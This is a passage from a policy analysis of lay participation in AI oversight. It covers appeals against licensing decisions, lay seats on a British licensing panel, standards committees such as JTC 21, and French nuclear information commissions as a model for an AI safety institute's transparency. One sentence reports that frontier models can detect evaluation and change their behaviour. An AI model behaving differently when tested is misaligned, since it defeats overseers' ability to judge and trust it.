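An *appeal* is the last step. The business committee wants people to know what right of challenge they have, but telling people the rules doesn't entitle them to appeal. If only the applicant can appeal, the panel will face a second hearing whenever it refuses and almost never when it approves, which gives members a reason to approve. To counter this, a hospital trust or a patients' group would need a right to challenge approvals. The lay votes stand if the appeal judges check only that the panel followed the law and treated everyone fairly, but if the judges can decide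 for themselves how much risk is acceptable, they may overrule the lay members at the first appeal.

The regulator might also have to suspend the model after release. If criminals began using it to attack hospitals on a Saturday night, the regulator should not wait for the seven-member panel to meet. The chief executive could suspend the model at once, and the panel could confirm or lift the suspension within a week.

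### Whether a lay vote fits

In principle, this arrangement has the features that make an HFEA seat work: members vote on decisions that involve value judgements, the body publishes its reasons and, if the Act provides it, members have security of tenure. The difficulties are practical, and some are worse for AI than for fertility treatment.

One difference from the HFEA is the number of cases. If five developers each brought three important models a year, an AI licensing panel would have 15 applications, and a lay member who sat on half of them would see seven or eight. Reassessments after material changes would add some. HFEA committees can compare a new condition with the many they have already approved, but an AI panel would have few precedents, and the early ones would quickly go out of date as models improved. The human rights committee's proposed body would have many more cases, because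 it would deal with products such as recruitment software as well as frontier models. The product cases also suit lay members better, since it's easier to judge whether an employer's software treats applicants fairly than whether a general-purpose model is too good at hacking.

The size of the file is another problem. Members had only a few documents to read in the Exeter fertility case, but the papers on a frontier model could run to hundreds of pages, most of them about test methods. Lay members would rely on a summary, and whoever wrote it would have a lot of influence over the vote. The regulator could ask two reviewers for separate summaries, or give one lay member the job of presenting the effects on the public, much as NICE does with evidence from patients. Neither step would help lay members find a flaw deep in the full papers, though most of the specialists would miss it too.

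Secrecy does more damage at a licensing body than at AISI, because published reasons are one of the main grounds for having a lay vote. A licensing body could not publish the details of a biological test. If it published only one line refusing a licence on security grounds, outsiders could not tell whether the lay members had argued, agreed or misunderstood. Lay members with security clearance could still vote on a secret file, but the public would have to take their contribution on trust. Ministers may not want a panel to decide such cases. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister decides without a panel whether to block a company takeover that threatens national security. An AI law would probably contain a similar override. Lay members should at least be able to record how often ministers used it.

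Speed matters less for a licence than for an evaluation, because a developer that needs a licence has to wait for the decision. Amodei's November proposals include a possible delay of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If companies can accept that delay, a panel has time to meet twice. A decision to apply the brakes allows less time. Under Anthropic's bill, an evaluator has 72 hours to raise the alarm, which would leave a part-time lay member almost no chance to help.

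Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to licensing itself. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that one licensing body could deal with every risk of such a general technology, expects AI companies and anti-AI groups to put political pressure on it, and thinks it would concentrate too much power. Lay members would do little to meet these objections. A secure term of office would make them harder to pressure, and someone with no career in AI has less to gain from pleasing a developer. But a panel of seven that could keep a widely useful product out of the country would be powerful whoever sat on it. Limiting licences to the few models that AISI finds more capable than anything already on sale would reduce that power, though it would also give lay members even fewer cases.

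A lay seat suits a body that grants permission in advance, under a law that leaves it room for judgment. It fits best where the body handles particular uses of AI, as the human rights committee's might. The fit is weaker for frontier models but still justifies a few seats, provided that most decisions are not made under the security override. People who can order an emergency stop have little use for lay members until afterwards, when someone should review whether they were right to order it or to hold back.

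### Should the safety institute become the regulator?

The campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning AISI itself into the licensing body. AISI would become an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards on frontier models, under the science and technology department that Burnham has since abolished. In a version written for any country, ControlAI proposes doing the same with every national AI safety institute. There would then be no choice between putting lay members on the institute and putting them on the licensing body, because the two would be the same body.

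Staffing is the best argument for making AISI the licensing body. Many of its technical staff took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*. It would be hard to recruit a second team of that quality, and a regulator without one would depend on AISI for most of what it knew. Combining testing and licensing isn't unusual. FDA staff analyse the evidence on a drug, and FDA officials then decide whether to approve it. AISI would also gain powers. Anthropic could legally withhold Mythos 5.1 from a testing unit, but it could not so easily withhold it from a body whose permission it needed.

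The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to be an independent technical body, separate from any regulator. The last government also wanted this separation, and its 2025 plan to put AISI on a statutory footing was meant to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers and Law. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that the human rights committee would also give AISI a legal basis alongside the new regulator. OpenAI has called for AISI to have a central role in any British regime, which could equally mean testing models for a regulator or becoming one.

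The most practical reason to separate testing from licensing is candour. A company's lawyers would have good reason to restrict what its engineers share with AISI's testers if those testers could also block the product. A legal right of access would oblige the company to hand over the model and its documents, but not to volunteer which weakness most worried its engineers.

Separating testing from licensing also makes mistakes easier to find. If AISI underestimated a model and a separate regulator licensed it on that evidence, the regulator would have good reason to investigate the testing. A single organisation that had done both would have to admit two errors. And if its staff knew that a certain result would mean refusing a licence to an important company, they might be tempted to adjust the test, perhaps without noticing.

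A merger would give lay members of the institute something to vote on, which they lack now, but it would also put those votes in the same body that produces the test results. Parliament would have to protect the findings by law, as it does at the National Audit Office, and give the licensing panel its own staff. The merged body would then contain two organisations under one chief executive, who could still put pressure on either. With two separate bodies, lay members would sit at the regulator and question AISI's scientists about measurements the panel had no power to change.

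## Writing AI standards: who sits on the committees

Besides a limit on risk, a licensing panel would need detailed specifications, such as how many simulated break-ins a developer must run before applying. In most industries, standards bodies write these specifications. Several already have places for consumers and trade unions, so they seem well suited to including lay members.

The EU relies on them heavily for AI. Its AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that shortlists job applicants, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", but leaves details such as the level itself to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. In 2021 they created a committee called JTC 21 to write AI standards. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies from across Europe, and still include the British Standards Institution (BSI).

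### How a European AI standard is made

One of JTC 21's drafts, prEN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a developer organises its own checks. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how such standards are developed.

It starts with a formal *request*. The Commission asked for AI standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025.

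The committee may not need to write a new standard, because many European standards begin as international ones. JTC 21's international counterpart is SC 42, a joint committee of the global standards organisations ISO and IEC. Each participating country has one vote on SC 42. A draft passes if two-thirds of those countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. SC 42 had already produced a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules, partly because the standard and the Act had fundamentally different ideas of risk. ISO's management standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights.

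A *working group* of experts then writes the draft. In the *enquiry* that follows, each national body consults its mirror committee and casts its country's vote. Members of the public can read the draft on their national body's website and comment. Normally the working group revises the text and the countries hold a second, *formal vote*.

Finally, Commission officials check the standard and publish a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. From then on, the authorities presume that a developer who follows the standard meets the matching requirements of the Act. The EU's highest court has ruled that such standards are part of EU law, even though private organisations write them.

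### Who attends, who votes and who pays

| Participant | Way in | Vote on the standard | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company expert | A national standards body appoints them | Through the national body | Their employer |
| Consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations recognised in EU law | EU law requires CEN and CENELEC to include them | None, but they can appeal | The EU, through grants |
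| Other European associations | CEN and CENELEC accept them as observers | None | Themselves |
| Commission officials | They attend as observers | None | The Commission |
| BSI consumer volunteer | BSI's network places them on British committees | A say in the British position | BSI pays expenses but not for their time |

The recognised organisations are ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms. Only the first three speak for the public, because Small Business Standards represents businesses. On average the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, which has to cover all their standards work, from lifts to household appliances. Small Business Standards receives the most, €1.65 million, and also leads the working group writing the standards on risk management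 and quality management.

The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that individuals can always ask to join the committees through their national standards body. But national bodies do not always direct their offers at the public. In *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS, offers the country's "market players" access to both JTC 21 and SC 42.

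Nobody outside the committee can check how many of its experts work for companies. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that large technology firms dominate the committee. The Commission replied that, in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But the results are on a closed website, the membership list omits employers, and an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients.

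### BSI's consumer volunteers

A place in BSI's Consumer and Public Interest Network is the nearest thing to a lay seat in standards work. The network began in 1951 as a women-only organisation, according to the Journal of Trading Standards' *Speaking out for consumers* (2022). According to BSI's *Consumers and Standards*, BSI and the government fund the network, and its representatives sit on hundreds of committees.

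BSI trains its volunteers and doesn't require earlier experience of standards, so a recruit can be as lay as anyone at the HFEA. But the volunteers represent consumers, which makes the role partly a stakeholder seat, and BSI calls them "consumer experts". They are unpaid apart from travel and subsistence costs, according to BSI's *Become a consumer representative*, whereas the HFEA pays its members. Unpaid work probably favours people who are retired or comfortably off.

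A volunteer on a British AI committee would also have only an indirect influence on the final decision. They would have to persuade the rest of the committee, and the British position would then be one of more than 30 national positions in Europe.

### How much the public's representatives change

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) provides the fullest evidence on AI standards, drawing on interviews with people in JTC 21 and with civil society groups. ETUC's representative, Philippe Saint-Aubin, commented on a 60-page standard, and his suggestions ended up in a single footnote. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC recalled that six years of work on one standard changed one line.

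Even industry experts were lucky to see their contributions in one to three lines of a finished standard, according to David Filip, who led an international working group on trustworthy AI. Counting lines may also miss influence at the planning stage. Saint-Aubin helped shape Filip's programme of work, drawing attention to the UN's goal of decent work when others concentrated on industry and innovation. In another group, which was writing a standard on algorithmic bias, people without computing backgrounds prompted an annex on how cultural norms differ. The discussion paper is better evidence of how influence works than of how common it is, because it had few interviewees and its author took part in an ETUC taskforce on AI.

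Giovannini's other examples suggest that evidence alone may not be enough. When a committee was setting maximum surface temperatures for household appliances, ANEC presented research from burns specialists showing that existing limits were unsafe. She said industry representatives kept those limits, and she thought they did so because of the cost of thicker or different materials. A lay member without ANEC's research would have had an even weaker case.

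A standard for lifts had a more encouraging outcome. Five manufacturers dominated the drafting and chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for people with impaired sight, but the Commission refused to give the standard legal effect. The public was protected because an official could reject the standard at the end of the process.

### Speed, secrecy and consensus

JTC 21 has since become more open in some ways. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. But the committee fell behind schedule, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the countries approved a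 draft at the enquiry, it would skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version.

A disability charity could therefore point out a flaw during the enquiry, and the first version could still be published with that flaw. Developers would design their systems around that version. The law firm CMS says the delayed drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Outsiders are likely to have something to add on these subjects.

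The measures also weaken the main protection for people who cannot win a vote. Standards bodies define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group affected, so one consumer representative who keeps objecting can sometimes hold up a draft. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that insiders leading the work on several AI standards asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the usual process. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the full working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry.

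Secrecy makes it even harder to object. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), meant to help outsiders follow JTC 21, warns that current projects are confidential and refers readers to their national body for details. Experts may not reveal who said what. Under these rules, a lay member could not publish a dissent from a draft or show the public what they had tried to change. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was still pressing the Commission about agendas, minutes and membership.

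### Are standards a natural home for lay members?

The case for lay members is that technical wording can settle questions of value. James Davenport, a BSI representative, gave the Ada Lovelace Institute the example of software that shortlists job applicants. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply and the employer wants ten names. The software could choose five of each, eight men and two women to match the applicants, or some other split. Davenport said that neither UK nor EU law specified which, but a computer program has to have an answer. Lay members' views on which split is fair are worth hearing alongside those of engineers.

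JTC 21's experts tend to avoid such questions. Ansgar Koene, another BSI representative, said that they "dance around" the meaning of terms like "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to decide it. Instead, they write procedures that set out the steps a developer must take and the records it must keep. The Commission's checklist encourages this. It requires a standard to avoid interpreting the law but also to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and a committee can hardly do both when the law is vague.

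The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* says the committees will have to make "broader discretionary choices" anyway. That seems right, because each company will answer for itself any question the committees leave open. A lay member could at least ask the committee to require developers to publish their answer.

But the work suits few lay people. A standard takes two to five years, and Saint-Aubin put the effort at two to ten hours a month for each one. Over five years that is 120 to 600 hours. Members also have to attend nearly every meeting if they want the others to listen. HFEA members work three days a month, which would cover about two standards at their busiest stage. An organisation with paid staff can spread this work among several people and keep going when one leaves, which is a good reason to prefer stakeholder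 seats for drafting.

Some critics would rather keep value questions away from standards bodies. Giovannini argues that governments should either pay for much more public participation or stop using standards to carry out public policy. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, takes a similar position on employment in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, insisting that standards must not interfere with workers' rights or collective bargaining.

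A lay vote would be more useful when a public authority decides whether to accept a finished standard. This is similar to deciding whether to grant a licence, and lay members can judge whether a standard gives enough protection without having drafted it. In the EU, officials in the Commission's AI Office make this decision. If Britain creates an AI regulator, its lay members could vote on which standards to recognise. This would also give them more to do, since they might see only a few frontier licences a year.

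### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

JTC 21's standards for the Act cover high-risk uses of AI, so they do little to regulate the frontier models that safety institutes test. For those models, the EU drew up a code of practice using a much faster method. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Independent experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Participants commented on three drafts but had no vote. The Commission published the final code in July 2025, about ten months after the first meeting. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, though Meta declined.

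The process had 1,000 participants and was open to far more people than a standards committee, but access was uneven because the chairs held separate workshops with the model developers. The invitation was aimed at organisations and experts, so ordinary members of the public had no obvious way to take part. The result still left the hardest question of value to the companies, since each signatory sets its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable.

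### When an institute writes the standard

Safety institutes write specifications too. The American centre has had "Standards" in its name since 2025. In 2024, under its original name, it published draft guidelines on how developers should prevent misuse of their models, then issued a second draft in January 2025. The guidelines were voluntary and nobody outside the government had a vote on them, but anyone could read and comment on them before they were final.

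AISI is moving in the same direction. In April 2026 the government said that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating AI models that July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reported that in October Britain and Canada agreed to work together on AI security standards that both countries could recognise. AISI was also preparing more ambitious standards for the G20 meeting in Miami at the end of November, which IBTimes UK describes as proposed international technical standards for governments to discuss. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in place by the summit he will host on 27 and 28 November 2027.

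Governments may not adopt AISI's proposals. The Associated Press noted that Donald Trump, who hosts the Miami meeting, has dismissed the need for international guardrails. But SC 42 or a British regulator could still use a rejected proposal as a first draft. The experience of ANEC and ETUC suggests that outsiders seldom change more than a few lines later on, so whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence.

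A rule that gave lay seats to standards bodies but not to institutes would therefore miss some of the most important drafting. Ministers could also unintentionally bypass it by asking AISI instead of BSI to draft a text. The rule would work better if it required lay members on any public body that writes specifications for judging AI developers. Ministers could apply that rule to AISI, but they could not impose it on CEN, CENELEC or ISO, which are private organisations with members in many countries. With those bodies, they could only fund volunteers and press for open drafts.

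The usual objections to lay members at AISI are weaker for standards work. Developers must be able to read a standard to follow it, so AISI could keep most of the text public and restrict only dangerous test details to people with clearance. Speed is also less of a problem, because almost a year separates the Miami and Manchester meetings. AISI could publish its proposals in full, allow three months for comments and answer them in writing. It could also ask BSI to provide two or three of its trained volunteers for the drafting group, and pay them for their time.

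## Reporting to the public: the French nuclear commissions as a model

AISI can publish most of the standards it writes, because developers have to read them to follow them. It can't do the same with its test results, and outsiders have trouble telling what it has left out. People who live near a French nuclear plant similarly depend on the operator and the regulator to tell them what happens there. French law gives them a local information commission (CLI), which follows the site on their behalf. The commission has no say in whether the plant runs, but it has legal rights to information. An evaluator could grant similar rights without letting anyone vote on its test results.

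### From a government circular to a law

The first commissions date from the late 1970s, according to a guide for new members by ANCCLI (2020), their national association. On 15 December 1981 the prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, sent officials a circular asking for a commission beside each large energy installation. A circular instructs civil servants but does not bind companies, so the commissions depended on operators being willing to talk to them, much as AISI now depends on developers.

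That lasted for almost 25 years, until the law of 13 June 2006 on nuclear transparency and safety gave the commissions a legal basis and rights against the operators. A 2008 decree, reproduced in FAOLEX, a database of national laws, divided their members into four categories. The Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire's *Décret no 2019-190 du 14 mars 2019* (2019) moved the rules into the environmental code and added members from neighbouring countries at sites in border departments (roughly equivalent to counties).

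Politicians have continued to adjust the system. A new reactor beside an old one does not legally count as a change to the old one, so its builder might have had no duty to involve the commission. A National Assembly committee accepted *Amendement no CD154*, proposed by its rapporteur, Decodts, which would require the builder to inform the commission when applying for environmental authorisation.

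The law of 21 May 2024 (text in Ineris, 2024) created a new regulator, ASNR, by merging the nuclear safety authority, ASN, with IRSN, the state institute that advised it. It also gave ASNR the task of helping citizens understand radiation protection. Before the law passed, ANCCLI (2024) pointed out that the bill left the transparency rules to the new regulator's internal regulations. The commissions had good reason to be uneasy, because a regulator can rewrite its own regulations more easily than Parliament can amend a law.

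### Who sits on a commission

France had 34 commissions in 2020. The 2019 decree sets a minimum share for each category of member:

| Category | Minimum share | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Elected politicians | 40% | Deputies, senators, and regional, departmental and municipal councillors |
| Environmental associations | 10% | Groups active in the department |
| Trade unions | 10% | Unions representing staff of the operator or its contractors |
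| Qualified people and local interests | 10% | People chosen for their knowledge of nuclear matters or communication, and representatives of local business and the health professions |

These minimums add up to 70%, so the president of the departmental council, who appoints the members, has some freedom in filling the rest. The CLI de Chinon (2025), which monitors a power plant on the Loire, has eight union members and eight from the last category. Members serve for up to six years, can serve again, and receive travel expenses but no pay. The chair must be an elected politician. To reduce the politicians' weight, left-wing deputies proposed four groups of equal size in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house.

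Most of these people are not strictly lay members, because they hold their seats as politicians, representatives or experts. A village mayor sits on the commission because voters elected them, and may know nothing about reactors. The union members may work at the plant. ANCCLI's guide lists scientists, doctors, teachers and firefighters as examples of qualified people. A resident who holds no office and represents no organisation can attend the public meetings but has no seat by right. France therefore provides much more evidence about which powers help outsiders to watch an industry than about whether lay seats work.

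### What a commission can ask for

The 2006 law requires the operator, the regulator and other state services to give the commission the documents it needs. The operator must also tell the commission about any incident or accident as soon as possible.

French law lets anyone ask a nuclear operator for what it knows about the radiation risks of its plant. The operator must tell the commission about the request within eight days, and must also send it the answer. The commission can therefore see what people are asking and whether the operator has replied. Commission members ask their own questions at meetings, which the operator and the regulator may attend without a vote, and the minutes record what happened.

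A commission can check the operator's figures by having its own samples taken near the plant. It can also pay for expert studies, including studies of local people's health. The chair proposes each study, a full meeting or the commission's executive approves it, and the public can see the results. A chair who dislikes an idea can probably keep it off the agenda.

Ministers and the regulator can consult the commission on any project at the site, and must do so when the project needs a public inquiry. The commission can also decide by majority vote to take a safety question to the regulator, ministers or the High Committee for Transparency, a national body that brings together officials, operators and civil society.

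The decree requires at least two full meetings a year and at least one meeting open to the public. If the commission has not met for two months, a quarter of its members can require a meeting on a particular subject. If nine months have passed without a public meeting, a quarter can also require one, which must take place within three months. These rules give minorities some protection, but associations and unions that hold only their 10% minimums have a fifth of the seats between them, so they would still need a few councillors to join them.

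Each commission publishes a yearly report, and ASNR (2026) notes that the commissions put their news and minutes online. ANCCLI also expects members to pass on what they learn. A doctor might tell patients, for example, and a union delegate might tell colleagues.

A commission cannot grant or refuse a plant's licence, or shut a plant down. The government authorises new plants by decree after consulting the regulator, and the regulator can suspend any plant that poses a serious and imminent danger.

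### Fessenheim and the ageing reactors

Fessenheim, on the Rhine near the German and Swiss borders, was France's oldest working nuclear plant until it closed, and its commission was among the first. French reactors have no fixed closing date. The regulator reviews each one every ten years and decides whether it can keep running and under what conditions. When reactor 1 reached its third review, the commission asked scientists from GSIEN, a group that had criticised the French nuclear programme since the 1970s, to examine the operator's results.

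In July 2011 the regulator concluded that the reactor could run for another ten years if its operator, EDF, thickened the concrete slab beneath it and added a backup means of cooling, and EDF did both. The slab was unusually thin, so in a severe accident molten fuel might have burned through it and contaminated the groundwater of the Rhine plain.

It is hard to say how much credit the commission deserves. The regulator had its own specialists, and the Fukushima accident four months earlier had drawn attention to loss of cooling. The commission did at least get a second review of the file, from experts EDF had not chosen, before the regulator decided. It played no such part in the plant's closure in 2020, which the government decided after a long political argument. The CLIS de Fessenheim (2025) was still meeting and choosing its delegates to ANCCLI in April 2025, because a closed plant takes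 many years to dismantle.

Each commission can send four delegates to ANCCLI, one from each category, and ANCCLI speaks for all the commissions nationally. Its president, Jean-Claude Delalonde, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into nuclear safety, according to an Assemblée nationale transcript. The inquiry introduced ANCCLI as the body that represents the population in dealings with the regulator.

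National representation was useful when France's 32 reactors of 900 megawatts came up for review together, as they approached the 40 years of operation their designers had assumed. ANCCLI and IRSN organised technical meetings where commission members could question specialists who were still working on their analysis. From September 2018 to March 2019, the High Committee ran a wider consultation, with meetings near the plants.

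In February 2021 the regulator let the reactors continue operating if EDF made a series of safety improvements, and it required EDF to report publicly each year on its progress. The meetings may or may not have prompted the reporting requirement, but each commission now has a list of promises and dates that a councillor can check without knowing any reactor physics.

### Money, operators, secrecy and reach

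The commissions have never had much money. Under the 1981 circular, local councils were expected to pay, because they received business tax from the plants, and the state was also to contribute a share of its own tax on nuclear installations. Around 2010 France was abolishing the business tax, and the share of the nuclear tax had still not arrived, according to a written question published by the Assemblée nationale. The state was then paying a little over €600,000 a year for all the commissions and ANCCLI together, and had agreed an extra grant in 2009, according to an answer also published by the Assemblée. Split equally between about 35 commissions, with nothing for ANCCLI, €600,000 comes to roughly €17,000 each, which might not cover one independent study. Deputies kept asking about the funding, and one of them, Gille, reminded the ecology minister in *Question écrite n° 125187* how many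 duties the 2006 law had given the commissions.

The department's staff normally run the commission, and the department's council votes on its budget. This means a council that benefits from a plant's taxes and jobs controls the funding of the body that monitors the plant. Local politicians also hold at least 40% of the seats. A mayor whose town depends on the plant has reasons to keep disputes minor, though some of the politicians will be fierce critics of the plant.

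Operators also have some control. Their representatives receive the same papers as the voting members, so a commission can't easily prepare a difficult question in private. The 2015 report by ASN, the regulator, describes one form of participation that requires the operator's consent. In it, ASN urged operators to share files as early as possible so that commissions had time to form a sound opinion, and argued that commissions needed experts who worked for neither the operator nor ASN. Nine years after the law, then, some commissions were still getting files late and lacked independent advice.

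French law also protects defence secrets and much commercial information. A commission can ask whether a plant would withstand a deliberate aircraft crash, but it is unlikely to see the analysis.

It is unclear how many local residents the commissions reach. ANCCLI's guide describes the minutes, websites and newsletters they produce, but these do not show how many people read them. In 2016 only about half of the residents near French nuclear plants collected the free iodine tablets the authorities offered for use in an accident, so official information about nuclear safety of any kind seems to have a limited audience. ANCCLI wrote in its 2024 opinion that consultations had become more common, with mixed success, because citizens felt that officials asked for their views after making the decision.

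### Why information rights suit an evaluator

AISI's findings are like readings of the radioactivity near a nuclear plant. Nobody should vote on the readings, but outsiders can reasonably ask to see them, to know how often they are taken, and to pay for a second set. Under the accountability test that Rost takes from Mark Bovens, a French commission largely meets the conditions on information and debate. It only partly meets the condition on consequences, because it can embarrass an operator or report it to the regulator but cannot punish it.

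Information rights also give lay members a task they can do well without technical training. They can notice, for example, that AISI finished testing a model in March and had published nothing by September.

Rost argues that disclosure works for simple tools, such as software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, because a reviewer with access can understand them. But recent frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so even full access to their inner workings may not let an overseer judge them. This is a strong argument against expecting a commission to judge models, but a weaker one against a commission that oversees the institute, because the people who decide whether to publish a result can explain their decisions and leave records.

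The harder problem is that a commission without a vote could collect documents and ask good questions for years without changing anything, while the institute cited it as proof of its openness. The French experience does not rule this out. The commissions are most useful when another body, such as the regulator, Parliament or the press, is willing to act on what they find.

### What AISI publishes and who can hold it back

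AISI publishes a lot for a body that handles secret information. It releases the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, reports on individual models such as Mythos Preview, and its testing software, Inspect, which is free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect.

But an outsider can't compare what AISI has published with what it has tested. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had had early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan replied that the government did not give a running commentary on which models it was testing, because of commercial and security sensitivities. In an April answer, also reproduced there, he put the total tested at more than 30 models. In October he announced that AISI was testing the newest models but did not name all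 of them, as The Indian Express noted.

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and to hold back proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. These reasons are sensible, but "sensitive" could cover almost anything, including a result that embarrasses a minister. AISI repeated in a review of its first year that it could not release everything.

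Developers and ministers can also hold results back. A developer can claim that a finding is proprietary, or refuse to share its next model if it dislikes how AISI reported on the last one. Ministers can because AISI is part of a government department. There is no sign that a British minister has suppressed a result, but outsiders would have no reliable way of finding out.

Ministers have sometimes been open. For example, Downing Street published the warning from de Zoete and Burnikell the day after they wrote it. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, Burnham wants developers to tell governments and the public about the risks of their technology and to report incidents quickly. His four aims do not include a similar duty for AISI.

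Parliament has had difficulty arranging a meeting with AISI. In September 2026 a committee investigating AI and the future of work complained that it had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. In a letter that UK Parliament published, the committee gave the institute until 15 September to reply. A charity or a lay adviser would presumably wait longer for a meeting.

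Members of the public can use the Freedom of Information Act, which normally gives a department 20 working days to answer. But the Act allows refusals on national security and commercial grounds. It also does not cover AI companies, whereas French law lets people question the nuclear operator directly. People also have to know that a test took place before they can ask a useful question about it.

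### How the American reports stopped

Publication at CAISI, the American centre, depended on the goodwill of a few officials. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and gave no explanation, Transformer reported. In June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and CAISI was to keep testing in private.

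Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the pause. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited him and the president's science adviser to help run the centre that spring, according to a report summarised by CNA. The executive order, signed on 2 June, set up a separate, classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. It let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

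Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter asking the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the work on national security, but argued that open findings helped other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

The pause was not complete. In July CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and NIST published the preliminary results on its website. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber-attacks. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited this assessment in a letter of 13 August. He complained, however, that CAISI no longer published what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study both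 in the AI Action Plan. He asked for the reasons by 1 September.

On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House had not answered the news agency's specific questions. Meanwhile Scale, an AI company, had released a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, which came from its collaboration with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

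The government may have had good reasons to keep some findings secret, since a report on how a model helps to attack a power grid could help an attacker. But a general pause withholds harmless details along with dangerous ones, and five months later members of Congress and journalists still had no official account of what the pause covered. A commission with the French rights would have learned how many finished reports Cairncross was holding back and on what grounds, and could have told Congress, though it could not have overruled him.

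### A commission for AISI

A British commission might have 20 members. Fifteen could be politicians, specialists and representatives of organisations. The other five would be lay members in the strict sense, paid and serving fixed terms. Under the French rule, a quarter of the members can call a meeting, so those five could call one by themselves.

| French commission | British equivalent | Main difficulty |
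|---|---|---|
| The operator reports incidents as soon as possible | AISI reports serious incidents in its own tests and passes on those that developers disclose | Developers may disclose little unless the law makes them |
| The operator forwards public requests within eight days | AISI records every evaluation in a register and explains within ten working days why it is withholding a result | Companies may not want a record of unreleased models |
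| The commission orders its own measurements and studies | The commission pays outside evaluators to repeat some of AISI's tests | Many evaluators also work for developers |
| The commission refers questions to the regulator or ministers | The commission refers questions to a parliamentary committee, or to an AI regulator if Britain creates one | A committee may have no time |
| At least one public meeting a year | AISI's directors answer questions in public twice a year | Some answers will be "we can't discuss that" |

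The register would be the most important of these. An entry might read: "Model tested in March for cyber and biological risks. Cyber summary published in April. Biological results withheld by the director on national security grounds. Next review in September." Such entries wouldn't help an attacker much, but together they would show whether AISI was withholding one result in ten or nine in ten, and whether a minister had begun deciding what to withhold. AISI could leave out the developer's name until the model was on sale. Companies already accept this kind of disclosure after a release. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on their 2026 models list weaknesses that AISI found.

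In October Narayan announced the British government's changes to a cyber security bill that would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and the later review of serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Many details were still undecided. Ministers could add a duty to send the commission a copy of each report, with dangerous details removed.

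A budget of 1% of AISI's £66 million a year would be £660,000, about what the French state paid towards its whole network of nuclear commissions around 2010, not adjusted for inflation. That would pay for a few repeat tests each year, which the evaluators could run on open-weight models without a developer's permission.

Ministers could start this with an instruction to AISI, as Mauroy did with his circular, but an Act would better protect the rights and the commission's budget.

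### No local site, foreign companies and faster change

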